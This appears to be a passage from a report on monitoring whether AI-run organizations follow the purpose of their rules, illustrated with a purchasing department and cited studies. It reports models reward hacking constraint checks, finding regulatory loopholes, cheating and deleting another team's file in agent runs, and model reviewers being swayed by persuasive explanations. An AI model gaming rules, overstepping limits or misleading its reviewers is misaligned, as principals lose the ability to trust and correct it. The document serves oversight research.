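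The version that worked gives the bonus only when likelihood falls within a band. The band runs from the likelihood of the original model's answer to the request with its constraints up to that of its answer without them. Below the band, the model gets only the constraint reward, and above it the model gets nothing. This protected quality but gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Other researchers have added a language model to check intent, as in the IFDecorator system.

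The trained models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and a language model rated the quality of their answers. The experiment also doesn't quite compare letter with purpose, because the request is part of the instruction's wording too, and "No. 0 1 2 3 4" fails the request on any reading. The program couldn't check that part of the wording, so the answer satisfied the check but not the instruction.

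In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar decline during training. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for meeting constraints that a program could verify. After 180 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Some answers contained little more than the words the constraints required, and later ones included empty section headings and a single phrase repeated at length.

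The same model did not collapse this way when the reward also scored whether the answer covered the required content. A version that closely matched the format of the original training prompts gave the same result. The topics still differed, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it supports including the substance of the task in the score.

The answers kept getting shorter after the reward reached its maximum and could no longer show any decline. A drift monitor could likewise track unrewarded quantities, such as how many suppliers the department contacts or how long it takes to compare their prices. The failed likelihood bonus is a reason not to turn those quantities into targets.

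### Finding loopholes in simulated regulations

Regulations, like training rewards, set measurable criteria and only partly state their purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to score well under a set of rules would find its loopholes. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, and the later amendments serve as an answer key. Another 20 contain planted loopholes in realistic settings, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds.

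In each system, a language model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second model translates the plan into actions from a list that the first model can't see, works out the consequences and calculates a score. The first model is then trained to write plans with higher scores. After each round, the software writes a patch for every loophole that a plan exploited and adds it to the rules. Any later plan that violates a patch earns nothing.

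On the reconstructed regulations, the trained model's plans exploited the gaps that prompted 61.25% of the real amendments. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched at least one amendment. A language model judged the matches, and its verdicts agreed with human verdicts on 93 of 100 test pairs.

Training accounts for only part of this result. Without any feedback, the untrained model recovered 53.75% of the amendments in the same number of plans. Public sources describe these loopholes, so the untrained model may have encountered some of them before. But prior exposure can't explain its results on the fictional systems, where it found 60.60% of the planted loopholes and the trained model found 52.10%. A request to maximise a score was therefore enough for the untrained model to find loopholes, and training helped it find more only in the real regulations.

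The safeguards that Liu and colleagues tried were weak. Models often refused when someone asked them outright for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to maximise a score. When the researchers asked the trained model to judge its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. A monitor that relies on an organization's agents to report their own gaming could miss most of it.

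Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, and their simulations can't show how often deployed agents behave this way. For current agents, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) shows cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the tracker's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). These rates cover more than gaming, because Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Faisal also reports that one agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

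### Closing loopholes one at a time

Principals might plan to close each loophole as agents find it. Liu and colleagues tested this by running five of the reconstructed systems for 100 rounds instead of 10. In one system, based on the US government's purchasing rules, the model found 46 distinct loopholes and the software added 42 patches.

The patches had some effect. In most of the five systems, the model reached its best score early, so the loopholes it found later were worth less. But it kept finding new ones through all 100 rounds. Many of the later plans used the same trick as earlier ones, reworded to fit the patches more closely. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

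When the penalties in the scoring scheme were multiplied by as much as 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole, but it still rediscovered most of the historical loopholes.

In the last round, 0% of plans passed in four of the systems and 17% passed in the other. The patches may have finally worked, or the rules may have become so dense that honest plans failed too. The purchasing department faces the same risk. A patch that adds up all orders to one supplier within 30 days would catch the split laptop order, but it would also catch three unrelated emergency repairs by the same plumber.

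Speed also matters, because closing loopholes one at a time works best when they are hard to find and quick to close. If the monitor needs *d* weeks to notice and close a loophole, and the department then needs *s* weeks to find the next, some loophole is open for *d*/(*d* + *s*) of the time. If the monitor takes eight weeks, that is 13% of the time when the department takes a year and 89% when it takes a week.

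Lawmakers are often slow to close loopholes. In a single run of the simulation of US drug-patent rules, the model first exploited a gap that Congress closed in 2003, then a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013, and then other practices that Congress had still not restricted by 2026.

Principals can reduce *d* by looking for loopholes before they issue a rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators use trained models for this, with human experts checking the findings. The purchasing department's principals could ask a model to make purchases with as little effort as possible under the three-quotes rule, then fix the wording before giving the rule to any real agent.

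When several agents share a record of their work, rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop it. In Vaid's experiments, nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Until the rule is fixed, other agents can learn the cheat from a visible rejection. Changing the rule is stronger than rejecting a single act, because a good change makes the copied cheat fail.

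Patches also make drift harder to measure, because counts under the old and new rules aren't comparable. The monitor can correct for this by applying the new rule to old records, but only if they contain enough detail to link related orders. In the earlier example, where failures fell from 90 to 35, a 30-day patch that catches all the split orders brings the count to 100 in both years, so the apparent improvement disappears. Each year's count still includes 30 justified emergency purchases.

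The department could get around the 30-day patch by spacing its orders 31 days apart, or by using two companies with the same owner. The principals could then broaden the patch to cover "all orders that meet a single need, however arranged". That wording would catch both tricks, but someone would have to judge what counts as a single need, which is the kind of judgement the principals had hoped to avoid by using a literal rule.

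### How far a gamed rule still limits harm

A rule may be worth having even if the department games it. The department has to keep orders small, arrange losing quotes or find a plausible label to favour a supplier, whereas without the rule it could hand that supplier a large contract in one step. These workarounds take effort and may leave evidence.

The purchasing department example shows when this argument works. The principals overpaid by $7,500 on the $30,000 cleaning contract, which was priced a third above the going rate, and by $1,500 on the laptops. In the first year, the department made 60 purchases like the cleaning contract and 10 like the laptops, and the overpayments came to $465,000. In the second year, it made 5 like the contract and 65 like the laptops, and the total fell to $135,000. The number of purchases that defeated the aim stayed at 70, but the rule had pushed the department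 into smaller abuses and cut the loss by 71%.

The department could instead have kept buying the large cleaning contracts and split each one into three orders of $10,000. If it had done this with the 55 purchases that changed from one year to the next, the overpayments would have stayed at $465,000. The literal check would have shown 35 failures either way, so the principals can't use the fall from 90 to determine whether their losses shrank.

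The difference arises because the three-quotes rule limits the size of each order that can be placed without quotes, while the loss depends on total spending. A limit on the total would protect the principals better. If the department could spend no more than $50,000 a year with any one supplier, it could overpay that supplier by at most $12,500 a year when paying a third above the going rate. The department might still get around the limit by using a second company under the same owner, but the owner would have to agree, and the arrangement would leave a second set of bank details.

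The argument is weaker when the rule sets a target and the organization is rewarded for meeting it. The bonus for quote files left the principals with nothing, and training on the literal reward made the models' answers worse, so offering no reward would have been better in both cases.

A gamed rule can also do harm by reassuring people. Principals who see failures fall from 90 to 35 may reduce the number of purchases they examine in other ways, which makes the department less likely to be caught gaming the rule. They can guard against this by keeping that number fixed, whatever the literal count shows.

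## Why a claim to have served the purpose is hard to refute

An organization that violates the wording of an instruction can claim that doing so served the instruction's purpose better. Sometimes this is true, as when the purchasing department bought a pump for a flooding basement without waiting for quotes. But the claim can be just as hard to refute when it is false.

### The argument in four premises

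A common worry about purposive compliance is that it allows an organization to justify almost any departure. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An instruction usually has several aims, at several levels of generality.
2. Most acts serve at least one of those aims.
3. Whether an act served an aim better than obedience depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the organization had obeyed.
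4. The organization holds the relevant facts and writes the account of what it did.

If all four are true, a reviewer who accepts appeals to purpose can seldom refute one.

Asking "why?" several times reveals the levels of generality. The three-quotes rule exists so that the department compares prices. It compares prices to pay a fair one, which keeps the firm's costs down, which helps the firm do whatever it was set up to do. The verdict can depend on which level the reviewer chooses, because an act can serve a higher aim while defeating a lower one. For example, overpaying a supplier that is also a major customer might bring in more business than it costs.

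An instruction can also have several aims at the same level, especially when the principal is a group. One director may have voted for the three-quotes rule to save money and another to satisfy the auditors. Textualists, who think judges should follow a law's clear wording, raise a similar problem about legislatures. Manning (2006) reports in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* that they contend that asking how a reasonable person would understand a text is more objective than searching for the purpose of a complex body with many members.

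With enough aims to choose from, even a bad purchase will probably serve one of them. Suppose a purchase made for no good reason has a chance *p* of serving any given aim, and that the aims are independent. With *n* aims, the chance that it serves at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.3, that chance is 30% with one aim, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Real aims overlap, so these figures are rough, but a department that can pick its aim afterwards will usually be able to defend the purchase.

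### Three defences of one purchase

Suppose the department gets no quotes before spending $24,000 on a year's supply of air filters, which its usual supplier delivers in one shipment. There is no emergency, and a reviewer asks why the department broke the rule.

The department first defends itself by saying that it saved money, because the supplier took 10% off the list price. The discount is real, but the reviewer calls a competing supplier and learns that it would have charged $21,000 for the same filters.

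The department then argues that the usual supplier has never missed a delivery, that a new one might, and that the firm's machines can't run without filters. This argument is harder to check because the reviewer has to work out how reliable the rival would have been. The rival turns out to have made 50 similar deliveries without missing one.

Finally, the department argues that long relationships with suppliers serve the firm's mission of making dependable products. No price or delivery record could refute this. The department could have given the same defence if the filters had cost $30,000. It could even have defended switching to the rival similarly, since saving money also helps the firm pursue its mission.

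Bayes' rule shows how much weight such a defence deserves:

odds after hearing the defence = odds before × *P*(defence | aim served) / *P*(defence | aim defeated).

If the department could offer the mission defence for any purchase, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The reviewer can't refute the defence but has no reason to be persuaded by it. The discount was slightly better evidence, because the department couldn't have cited it if the supplier had charged the full price.

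The department's changes of defence are also evidence. If it had chosen the supplier for continuity, it could have said so at the start, and shifting explanations can count in law as evidence of pretext (a stated reason that hides the real one). But an honest buyer may give the simplest reason first and add others when questioned, so one change of explanation proves little.

### Where the premises are weak

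Principals can rank their aims. If they say a fair price comes before good relations with suppliers, the mission defence no longer helps the department. In the earlier calculation, counting only the most important aim cuts a bad purchase's chance of passing from 97% to 30%.

A ranking can be short. Lawrence Shattuck, an officer who taught at the US Military Academy, gives an example in Military Review (2000), the US Army's professional journal. Army commanders write a statement of intent so that subordinates can adapt when a plan fails. One brigade commander wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do. When a subordinate asked for clarification, the commander said one task was the priority because another unit could not get through without it. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably much clearer than the written statement.

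A strict ranking can also produce absurd results. If price always comes first, the department would have to accept a week's stoppage to save $5. Principals can avoid this by saying how much of one aim they would give up for another, but they can't foresee every conflict.

The premise that most acts serve some aim is true only if very general aims count. The cleaning contract, for example, defeated both of the principals' stated aims. Serving one aim also isn't enough to show that an act served the purpose. The split laptop order may have saved a little time, but the principals still overpaid.

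Reviewers can estimate some counterfactuals. Choosing the usual filter supplier cost the firm $3,000 more than choosing its rival. Continuity justified that only if the extra risk of a stoppage with the rival, multiplied by the cost of a stoppage, exceeded $3,000. If a stoppage costs $20,000, the extra risk would have to exceed 15%. A statistical rule of thumb says that when something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the rival has made 50 deliveries without a stoppage, its risk is probably below 6% and the expected loss below $1,200, so continuity does not justify the extra $3,000.

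If the department claims that a stoppage would cost $1 million, however, a risk of 0.3% is enough to justify the choice. The reviewer would need about 1,000 deliveries without a miss to rule out a risk that high. Claims about rare disasters are therefore especially hard to refute, and the reviewer may do better to ask where the $1 million figure came from.

A reviewer can also go wrong by checking whether a reason is true without asking whether it explains the departure. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied a related mistake in explanations that language models write for people whose requests a rule system has denied. One family applying for US public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified them. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. This was true, but if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they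 would be turned down again.

Arunkumar V found that in 37% of the explanations that fully covered a true reason, no change to the facts cited would have reversed the decision. Model judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge was good at finding the faulty ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The rules in these tests determined every outcome exactly, which is rarely true of purchasing, but a reviewer can still ask whether acting on an explanation would work.

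For the filters, that question is whether getting quotes would have put the supply at risk. It wouldn't have, because the rule requires three quotes but doesn't require the department to accept the cheapest. The department could have collected them and still bought from its usual supplier. Continuity might explain why the department chose that supplier, but not why it skipped the quotes. To justify that, it has to show that collecting them would itself have done harm, as it would have during the flood.

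The rival's price and delivery record came from outside the department, but the reviewer still depends on the department to learn what its agents knew at the time and which alternatives they considered.

Finally, principals want some departures, so a defence that a reviewer can't refute may be true. Principals can require the department to prove that a departure served the aim, in which case the mission defence fails for lack of evidence. But the defence of a justified departure, such as the pump purchase, could fail too if nobody had recorded which suppliers had pumps in stock that day.

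A department can offer some defence of almost any departure from its instructions, but that doesn't mean almost any departure can be justified. A reviewer will seldom be able to refute the defence if the principals haven't ranked their aims, the department supplies all the evidence, and the reviewer has to disprove the claim. Principals can change all three conditions to some extent, but claims about rare disasters and distant benefits will still be hard to settle, as will questions about motive.

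### Honest misreading and pretext

Proving that a departure from instructions defeated their purpose doesn't show why the organization made it. Its agents may have misunderstood the purpose or used it as a pretext. Shattuck's study of four active-duty US Army battalions suggests that honest misunderstanding is common, even in an organization that works hard to explain what its commanders want.

Each battalion commander received an order from brigade level and spent a week turning it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The investigator devised two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, the company couldn't complete its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company completed its mission easily and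 had to decide what to do next. The statements of intent gave enough information to respond to both.

The battalion commanders said what they expected their subordinates to do, and the company commanders said what they would do without knowing those answers. Each of the 16 company commanders was given two surprises. The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' responses matched their intent in 17 of the 32 episodes, or 53%.

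People often quote a lower figure, 34%, which probably comes from *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000), a book chapter on the same study whose abstract gives only that number. The chapter and the Military Review article both explain the difference. In three of the 17 matches, the company commander had misread the situation and chose the expected action by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

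| What counts as a match | Episodes out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander judged it a match | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the coincidences | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without the substantially different decisions | 11 | 34% |

A reviewer who wants to know whether an act served the aim should use the figure that includes coincidences, because an act can serve the aim by luck. A principal deciding whether to trust the same subordinate again should use the figure that excludes them.

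The three substantially different decisions are harder to classify. The battalion commanders had watched recordings of their subordinates reasoning aloud, and good reasoning may have made the commanders lenient. They may also have seen that another action would serve their intent equally well. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared each response with what the commander expected, and no one carried out the decisions to see how they turned out.

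Nothing in the study suggests that the company commanders were trying to deceive anyone. One wanted to reposition a unit when there wasn't enough time. Some wouldn't deviate from their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the larger goal. Some disagreed with their battalion commanders about what a military term meant. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those with longer service did better.

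An outsider who saw only the decisions could easily have mistaken some of these errors for excuses. A commander who stays put because of a misunderstanding looks much like one who stays put to avoid danger and later cites the commander's intent. Shattuck and Woods report that unsuccessful commanders generally didn't mention the statement of intent, but a monitor can't rely on this as a sign of honest error. Anyone looking for a pretext would be sure to mention the intent.

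Suppose a department departs from its instructions 100 times, and 10 of those departures are pretexts that defeat the aim. If the other 90 are honest but miss the aim as often as the company commanders did, in 15 cases out of 32, about 42 of them will fail. About four in five of the 52 failures would then be honest, so a monitor that treated every failure as a pretext would usually be wrong. The real proportion could be very different, because the study was small and tested only situations that the plan hadn't covered.

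Patterns are more informative than single cases. If the department's mistakes are honest, some should hurt its usual supplier and others help it. Twenty mistakes that all help the same supplier are hard to explain as chance, although a shared misunderstanding could also make every decision favor that supplier.

The monitor can report drift without establishing the motive, but the principals need to know the motive to choose a remedy. Stating the aim more clearly might help if the organization misunderstood it, but would do little if the organization was using the aim as a pretext.

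### How far argument sways model reviewers

If an AI-run organization makes thousands of decisions a day, language models will probably have to do much of the reviewing. A reviewer should change its verdict when given a good reason, but it shouldn't excuse a bad act because the explanation is skilful.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how far arguments sway models that decide legal cases. It used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four "advocate" models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty "judge" set-ups, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, read one argument from each side and decided the cases.

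Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the arguments made no difference. The stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time.

These figures don't show that the judges were wrong to change their minds, because the cases had no agreed right answer and a judge ought to respond to a better argument. It is more worrying that swapping the order of the two sides changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, since there is no legal reason for order to matter.

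A purpose review can be more one-sided than a court case, because the reviewer may hear only the organization's account. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar. They had each AI judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. When the judges saw the argument but not their first answer, the six set-ups using large proprietary models changed their decision in 7% to 19% of trials. Most of the others changed theirs in more than 70%, and one in 93%. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that one-sided arguments shifted models' answers on controversial questions with two possible answers.

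How the argument was presented also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% or 18% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting, when it saw only the argument, and in 55% or 66% when it saw its own first answer followed by the argument as a user's reply. GPT-5.1 became less likely to change its decision in the second format. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But a monitor that lets a department contest a verdict should test whether its reviewer changes the verdict merely because someone objected, and could send objections to a fresh reviewer rather than the original one.

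Appeals to purpose were common but not especially successful. Three of the four advocates made purpose their main argument in more than half of their submissions. GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, did so in only 36%. Across all judges, submissions built mainly on purpose did worse than those built mainly on the wording of the law, on precedent or on the legal system as a whole. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to purpose when they have no better argument, so the appeal to purpose may not be what weakened their case. The labels were also rough, because the model that classified the main arguments agreed with the human labels only half the time. Still, the results don't suggest that model judges are especially easy to persuade with appeals to purpose.

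Tests with known right answers show more clearly whether an explanation helps or misleads a reviewer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but only 29.7% of those shown with a plain justification. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations made the judges more lenient without making them clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

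Plausible explanations led judges to accept even answers they had called "definitely incorrect" in 36% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for explanations with no specific content. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain justifications, so an account can mislead a reviewer even if nobody meant it to. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The size of the effect may differ for compliance reviews, which rarely depend on images.

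A stronger reviewer may help. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a small monitor sometimes approved violations after reading a model's reasoning, even though it had flagged them when it saw only the answer. A stronger monitor was rarely misled. Simpler precautions look less promising. Cai and colleagues tried warning the judges to be careful and having them answer the question themselves first, but the benefits were limited and varied between models.

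This leniency can produce a false trend. Suppose the purchasing department makes 100 bad purchases a year, and the reviewer rejects 42% of them when they come without an explanation and 30% when they come with one. If the department explains none of its purchases in the first year and all of them in the second, the failures the monitor counts will fall from 42 to 30, although the purchases are no better.

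The monitor can check for this by having the reviewer judge a sample of purchases both with and without the department's account. When the account is left out, the reviewer should still see facts that the monitor has confirmed independently, such as a plumber's report of the flood. Otherwise the reviewer could not tell the pump from the cleaning contract.

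## How far independent reviewers agree about purpose

Two reviewers may disagree about whether a purchase served the aim of the instructions, even when a monitor gives them the same confirmed facts and leaves out the department's account of the purchase. If this happens often, the monitor's figures could change because a different reviewer made the judgments, even if the department acted as before.

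If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two reviewers disagree on it, one of them is wrong. Two reviewers who disagree on 30% of cases must therefore be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because both may have misread the aim in the same way.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. This is misleading when one verdict is common, because the reviewers will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 purchases and each fails 10. If each picked their 10 at random, they would both pass about 81 purchases and both fail about 1, so they would agree on about 82%.

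Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If the two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 purchases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had failed 50 purchases instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80.

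*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a committee of three language models gave the same verdict as human annotators on 24 of 30 agent runs, but caught only one of the five violations the humans had found. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.14.

Kappa can also seem too low when violations are rare, as it did for the coders who looked for challenges in the career coach's conversations. A monitor can also report what share of the failures found by at least one reviewer were found by both. In the example with 90 agreements and 10 failures found by each reviewer, 5 of the 15 failures, or a third, were found by both.

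### Broad standards and narrow rules in nursing homes

The nursing-home study by Braithwaite and Braithwaite is the main evidence against the assumption that people check precise rules more consistently than broad standards. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which critics called "motherhood statements". They included a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity.

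To test the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, an experienced nurse inspected each home alone while a government team of two or three inspected it too. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Their total compliance scores correlated at 0.93 before they compared notes and 0.96 afterwards. On "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before discussion and 94% after.

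Chance agreement doesn't explain these results. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes got a "met" rating, and the two sides agreed about bad ratings as readily as good ones. If one side had marked every home three points lower than the other, however, the scores would still correlate perfectly, so a monitor measuring drift should also compare reviewers' average scores.

Three American studies compared pairs of inspections under much more detailed regulations. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams agreed on 8% of the deficiencies cited. In Tennessee, a second team cited 25% of the regulations the official team had cited. In New York and Massachusetts, the two teams agreed on 58% of the deficiencies.

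These percentages are not comparable with the Australian 88%, which also counts cases where both sides saw no problem. In Wisconsin, the teams cited 437 deficiencies in 20 homes and disagreed about roughly 400 of them. If they checked 500 regulations in each home, they disagreed on about 400 of 10,000 ratings, which would be 96% agreement by the Australian measure.

Converting everything to kappa gives a fairer, though rough, comparison:

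| Place | Timing of the two inspections | Reported agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, "homelike environment" | Same time | 88% of homes | 0.75 |
| Wisconsin | About 30 days apart | 8% of deficiencies cited | 0.1 |
| Tennessee | One day apart | 25% of the official team's citations | 0.15 |
| New York and Massachusetts | Same time | 58% of deficiencies cited | 0.7 |

The American estimates assume that inspectors checked several hundred regulations and cited few of them. They also pool all the regulations, which somewhat overstates the inspectors' agreement because some regulations are cited far more often than others. The Australian estimate assumes that homes met this standard as often as they met the average one.

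On this scale, the American study with simultaneous inspections did about as well as the Australian one. Timing may therefore explain part of the gap that Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute to the form of the rules. They reply that homes usually fix problems between visits, so a second team should find fewer, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more. This is a good argument, especially for Tennessee, where both teams came from the same department and visited a day apart. The studies are stronger evidence that broad standards can be as reliable as narrow rules than that they are more reliable.

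### How a long rule list widened discretion

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched more than 100 inspections and saw how precise rules can produce inconsistent verdicts. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards for American nursing homes, and with state rules added, most inspectors were checking more than a thousand. They could not keep that many in mind. One inspector said, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." Which ones they used depended on habit and their profession, so a team with a pharmacist found more pharmacy problems.

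In practice, inspectors often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. The same problem could produce three citations, one or none, depending on how hard they looked. They could pick a regulation that the home had broken before, which made the problem a repeat violation, or one whose breach had no real consequences. Lawmakers had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but each new rule gave them another regulation they could choose to cite.

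When a precise rule conflicted with its purpose, two inspectors could also agree on the facts and on the rule's meaning but reach opposite verdicts because only one of them considered the purpose. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them.

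Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one. They listed the evidence for and against compliance, then had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. Working this way probably contributed to their agreement as much as the wording of the standards did.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the standards' breadth from the effect of their number. It therefore doesn't show that the purchasing department's principals should replace a single precise rule about quotes with a broad standard, since one rule would not overload anybody. An earlier project in Wisconsin suggests that number matters. Pairs of professionals using just 11 criteria rated the quality of care with a reliability of 0.78, but a later test found almost no relationship between that measure and the number of citations government inspectors issued. A drift monitor can avoid some of these problems by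 counting bad purchases instead of broken rules, since one bad purchase might break several rules or none.

The Australian result has other limits. The study compared each team with a single nurse, though the researchers expected this to reduce agreement because one person misses things that a team notices. The figures show consistency only within each state, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states. The industry also had an unusually strong shared understanding of the standards, because 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on them. Strangers given a principal's sentence about fair prices would probably agree less.

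Inspectors may also have agreed so often because they looked only at what was easy to see. They checked residents' control of their money by asking about the home's system, looking at documents and talking to residents and visitors. If one team had done a full audit, it might have uncovered fraud and so disagreed with all the others. American inspectors who watched staff give out medicines often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that Australian inspectors missed on their initial visits.

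### When the inspected party argues its case

Australian homes could respond to their ratings and offer new information. Agreement on total scores stayed at 0.96 after they did so. But the team passed the home's information on to the independent nurse, so a misleading reply could have moved both the inspectors and the nurse to the same wrong rating. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the inspectors resisted persuasion.

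The inspectors had some protection because they relied heavily on residents, whose opinions the managers did not write. Reviewers of the purchasing department could use its suppliers in a similar way. If reviewers see only the department's file, a persuasive account may make their verdicts worse without reducing their agreement, since plausible explanations tend to make model judges more lenient. An account that persuades only some reviewers would also reduce agreement.

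Precise rules gave American nursing homes a different way to influence inspectors. Some administrators kept records that matched the inspectors' checklists, and one told Braithwaite and Braithwaite, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. Most inspectors then agreed that the home complied, while the rare inspector who checked more than the paperwork disagreed. In the purchasing department, a reviewer who telephones a rival supplier may disagree with the other reviewers for the same reason. A monitor should find out why reviewers disagree before trying to increase agreement.

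### Judging compliance with published AI specifications

Developers' specifications for AI models contain both precise rules and broad aims, so checking compliance with them is closer to a purpose review. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two reviewers, was 0.42.

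Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. A monitor that switched from Claude 4 Sonnet to o3 from one year to the next would report a large improvement even if conduct had stayed the same. The failure rate also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

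Judges disagreed about a response that gave a parent the home science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories undermined factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification, and fewer from oversights. They had designed the scenarios to force a choice between values, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conduct.

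*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with people. Three paid annotators each decided whether 60 responses complied with statements from OpenAI's specification. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On average, each annotator agreed with the model judges at least about as well as with the other two annotators.

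The three human kappas in SpecEval average 0.07, which the paper attributes to the large share of compliant responses. That may be right, but a model can easily match human agreement when humans barely agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. In its simulation, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and the paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

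People can agree much better when given a narrower question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, annotators decided whether a response was an example of one named violation. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the model judge. A purpose review might benefit from the same approach. "Did the department pay more than a rival supplier would have charged?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did this purchase serve the principals' aims?"

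### Rewriting rules and constraining how reviewers read them

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used five open models to judge whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The paper also tested two remedies borrowed from law.

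One remedy was to tell every judge how to read the rule. The researchers wrote 12 reading strategies, including a narrow one that resembles textualism, a broad one that resembles purposivism, and others based on more specific legal principles. They tried each strategy on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Judges with no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

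Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. A monitor that needs a literal check from a model should therefore ask for one explicitly and test whether the model does one.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once with each reading strategy. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict where a share *p* of the readings says the rule was kept, it is

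*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41. For the five rules tested, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

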